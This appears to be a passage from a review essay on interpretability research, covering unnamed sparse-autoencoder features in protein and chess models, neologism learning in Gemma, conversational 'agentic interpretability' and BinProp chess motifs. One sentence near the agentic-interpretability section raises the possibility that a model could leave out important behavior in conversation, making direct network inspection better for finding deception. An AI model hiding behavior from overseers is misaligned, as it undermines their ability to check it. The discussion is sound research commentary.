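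Omissions from the database can also make a feature look unnamed. Suppose a feature responds to every instance of a motif and to nothing else, but curators have recorded only 30% of the instances. Its precision will appear to be 0.3 and its F1 score 0.46, so it fails the test. Any such feature would fail if the database contained fewer than a third of the instances. A feature for a motif in little-studied proteins might therefore count as unnamed even though biologists have a name for the motif.

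Simon and Zou found a few missing labels by examining apparent false alarms. One feature responds to the Nudix box, a short motif that many proteins share. Only one of the proteins that strongly activated it lacked the label in Swiss-Prot, and InterPro lists a Nudix motif for that protein. Simon and Zou found a missing label for a peptidase domain the same way, and proposed new binding sites, which still need validation.

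Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025), in *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*, automated the search and compared features with more than 20 sources of annotations. They found at least 491 missing labels in CATH, a database that classifies protein structures. A researcher who checks names against CATH will therefore sometimes reject a correct one, but may accept a label that nobody has confirmed if they trust the feature instead.

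Setlur and colleagues tried a vocabulary that doesn't depend on curators. They took 44 measurements around each amino acid, mostly of how the protein's backbone curves, twists and packs together, and used them to predict where each feature responds. In layer 4, the measurements predicted 93% of features better than chance, compared with 61% for InterPro's labels. Most of the predictions were weak, though. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.01, only about 17% of all features scored above 0.3. The measurements came from structures predicted by AlphaFold, another AI model, so errors in those structures become errors in the labels.

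### Chess features marked "Not interpretable"

Maia-3 predicts which move a human player of a given rating will make. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder to study Maia-3. Like the transcoders for Leela Chess Zero, it imitates certain blocks of the network instead of rebuilding activations.

They set out to describe the first 20 features in each of two layers, which is close to a random sample because feature order is arbitrary. Many descriptions are long and specific, such as an enemy knight that the player's bishop attacks and an enemy bishop defends. Of the 38 descriptions in the paper's appendix, six (16%) read "Not interpretable" and a seventh reads "Not fully interpretable". The sample is small, so the true share of "Not interpretable" features could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 30%.

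Some of the named features are doubtful too. One responds to either a rook in the corner or a possible move by a center pawn, and another to either queenside castling or tension between two particular pawns. Chess players have no concept that covers either pair. Two other features have almost the same description, a square that pawns of both sides control. They may be duplicates, or they may respond to different situations that the labelers didn't tell apart.

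Monroe and colleagues wrote the descriptions themselves and don't give their playing strength, so we can't tell whether a master would have recognized something in the six uninterpretable features. They also didn't score the descriptions, whereas three rated players judged the features in the Leela Chess Zero study. A stronger labeler might not always do better. Maia-3 learned from players of all levels, including those rated below 600, and some features may represent patterns that attract beginners and that a master has learned to ignore.

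The share of uninterpretable features also depends on which layers researchers study and how they display activations. Monroe and colleagues chose these two layers partly because early tests suggested they were the most interpretable, so other layers may contain more features that nobody can name. Some features made no sense when the researchers looked at whole positions but became clear once they could see which square had activated them. With a less precise display, the same labelers would have counted those features as uninterpretable.

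### New words for people and machines

If the existing vocabulary is too small, people could add words to it. Hewitt and colleagues argue that existing words are not enough to understand AI, starting from the premise that people and machines divide the world up differently. A familiar name can hide this difference. When researchers call part of a network a "sentiment neuron", readers will assume that it tracks what people mean by sentiment. A new word would remind them that it probably tracks something different.

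One objection is that a long enough description in existing words can express any concept. Hewitt and colleagues grant that this may be possible but think it would be too cumbersome, since people can combine short words, as in "houseboat", but not whole paragraphs. On this view, a concept without a word is hard to discuss but may still be found.

Their method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the list of numbers that represents it. The training data are prompts containing the new word, each with a preferred and a rejected response. The rest of the model stays the same, so the model behaves exactly as before on prompts without the word.

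In the first demonstration, researchers asked Google's Gemma for answers within a certain range of lengths, such as 600 to 1,000 words. None of its answers to the test questions met the requirement. Many more did when a new word replaced "ensure" in the instruction to ensure a certain length. The second demonstration tested diversity. Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9 and nearly always answered 5 or 7, so 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including the right number, compared with 69% for ten random guesses. Gemma's guesses varied much more when the prompt included a new word trained to produce answers unlike the previous ones.

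Both words taught the model something people already understood. A third was meant to teach people what Gemma rated as a good response. Hewitt and colleagues trained it on the answers that Gemma had rated highest and lowest. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "good" in this sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one, and when they asked for the opposite, it refused. On average, Gemma rated its answers 3.8 out of 5 when asked for "good" ones and 3.2 when asked for the opposite. But to work out what the word meant, the researchers had to read the answers and describe them in ordinary English.

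The model can also supply the description. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven concepts, including flattery, short answers and wrong answers. On average, a new word closed 92% of the gap between Gemma's usual behavior and the training examples. They then asked Gemma what each word meant and put its explanation into the prompt in place of the word. The explanations closed 83% of the gap on average, but only 32% for a word that made Gemma use "like" very often. Even the best single-word synonym for each concept closed only 39% on average.

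When asked for synonyms of a word that produced one-sentence answers, Gemma gave "lack". Adding "Give me a lack answer" to a prompt shortened its responses from an average of 43 sentences to 16, for no reason a person would guess. The phrase also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. A description can therefore pass a test of its effect on a model without meaning anything to a person. The same could happen with feature names if the language model that scores them is the same as, or similar to, the one that writes them.

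Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) report in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* that a model asked about a new word occasionally makes up another one in its answer.

### Concepts taught in conversation

A single description has to suit every reader. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that a language model instead teach its concepts in conversation, tracking what the user knows and adapting its explanations. They imagine a chess player who understands sacrifices but struggles with slower positional play. After detecting this, a chess model would name a new concept and introduce it through puzzles slightly beyond the player's level. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's lines had no such help and couldn't ask questions.

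This would make a labeler's lack of training less of an obstacle but make the results harder to compare. A beginner and a master would have different conversations with the model, so if only the master learned a concept, it would be unclear whether the concept was too hard for the beginner or the model had taught it badly. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that people's answers become part of the method, which makes controlled experiments difficult. They suggest using language models in place of human users in some tests. But as "lack" shows, what one model conveys to another may still mean nothing to a person.

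The method also depends on a cooperative model. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues think methods that inspect the network directly may be better for finding deception, since a conversation could leave out important behavior. They illustrate their proposal with hypothetical examples rather than experiments.

### Motifs written as programs

Press and Golubev's work on explaining chess engine moves defines a concept as a short program that returns true or false for a position. The language model that writes the program has to produce a rule that a computer can check, but the rule doesn't have to match an established chess term. Their method, BinProp, has the model propose one concept at a time and tests it on 100,000 positions that favor the player to move and 100,000 that favor the opponent. Being ahead in material, for example, is true in 61.5% of the first group and 5.5% of the second. BinProp keeps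 a concept if the two percentages differ by more than one percentage point and the concept doesn't largely duplicate a stronger one.

To explain a move, BinProp uses a formula to rank a model's tested motifs. A motif ranks higher if it separates good positions from bad ones in general, and if it is true after this move but not after a weaker one. The language model then only puts the top motifs into words. This works much better than having the model invent motifs for each position. Anthropic's Fable 5 averaged 0.03 with invented motifs and 0.30 with motifs that the formula selected from its list. The score is the lowest of a motif's accuracies on three groups of unseen positions, so a motif that is wrong about every position in one group gets zero. Many invented motifs described incidental details, such as both sides having a queen and at least one rook, which stayed true after the advantage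 disappeared. BinProp also found useful motifs in Go, draughts and shogi without further adjustment.

It is less clear that people find the tested motifs more helpful. Titled chess players preferred explanations based on them 60% of the time, but the 95% confidence interval (48.5% to 70.9%) includes an even split.

BinProp produced 192 motifs across eight language models. Many are familiar chess ideas, but a few have no common name. One is true when the share of legal moves that risk losing the moved piece is at least 12 percentage points higher for the opponent. A player could learn to notice this, but nobody would have listed it as a concept to probe for.

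Press and Golubev test whether motifs separate good positions from bad ones, not whether an engine's network represents them. But each motif is a program that can label any number of positions, so researchers could train probes for all 192 motifs. They could also compare the motifs with the Maia-3 features that nobody could interpret. A close match would suggest that the labelers lacked a description for something the network represents.

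### What a missing name is evidence of

An unnamed feature may be the first sign of something people haven't discovered. *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (Adams et al., 2025) treats protein features that help to predict a property but have no known function as hypotheses about unknown mechanisms. Such features are worth testing in experiments, but the missing name is weak evidence of a discovery. The autoencoder may have merged two familiar concepts because they often occur together, like the stripes and the closeness in the bird example. It may also have split one concept among several features, each too narrow to match the usual term.

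A feature may even reflect the input rather than anything the network has learned. Simon and Zou shuffled the weights within each part of ESM-2, which destroys what the model learned in training, and trained autoencoders on the result. None of the features matched Swiss-Prot's biological concepts, but hundreds responded to particular kinds of amino acid and so had obvious names. Other regularities in the input could produce features that have no obvious name and are just as uninformative about the network.

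A study of unlabeled proteins, rather than features, illustrates how misleading a missing label can be. Lindsey's *Phages, protein language models, and the art of not fooling yourself* examines about 600 proteins of unknown function from viruses that infect bacteria. ESM-2's activations placed about 90 of them far from every known protein, in what looked like undiscovered families. But 94% of the 600 had a nearly identical match in larger databases, and most of the matching entries were also labeled "uncharacterized" or "hypothetical". Only 32 had no relative with a similar sequence, and none of those had a convincingly new structure.

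A test that doesn't require a name would give better evidence. Researchers could retrain the autoencoder from different random starting weights to see whether the feature reappears, or change the feature's value and watch the network's output. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, changed the values of features linked to known chess concepts in Maia-2, the predecessor of Maia-3. They chose positions where the model blunders when it imitates weak players but finds the best move when it imitates strong ones. For players rated below 1200, strengthening these features raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 42.7%, while a random control raised it to only 16.3%. An unnamed feature with an effect that large would be a much better candidate for a new concept than one that labelers had merely failed to understand.
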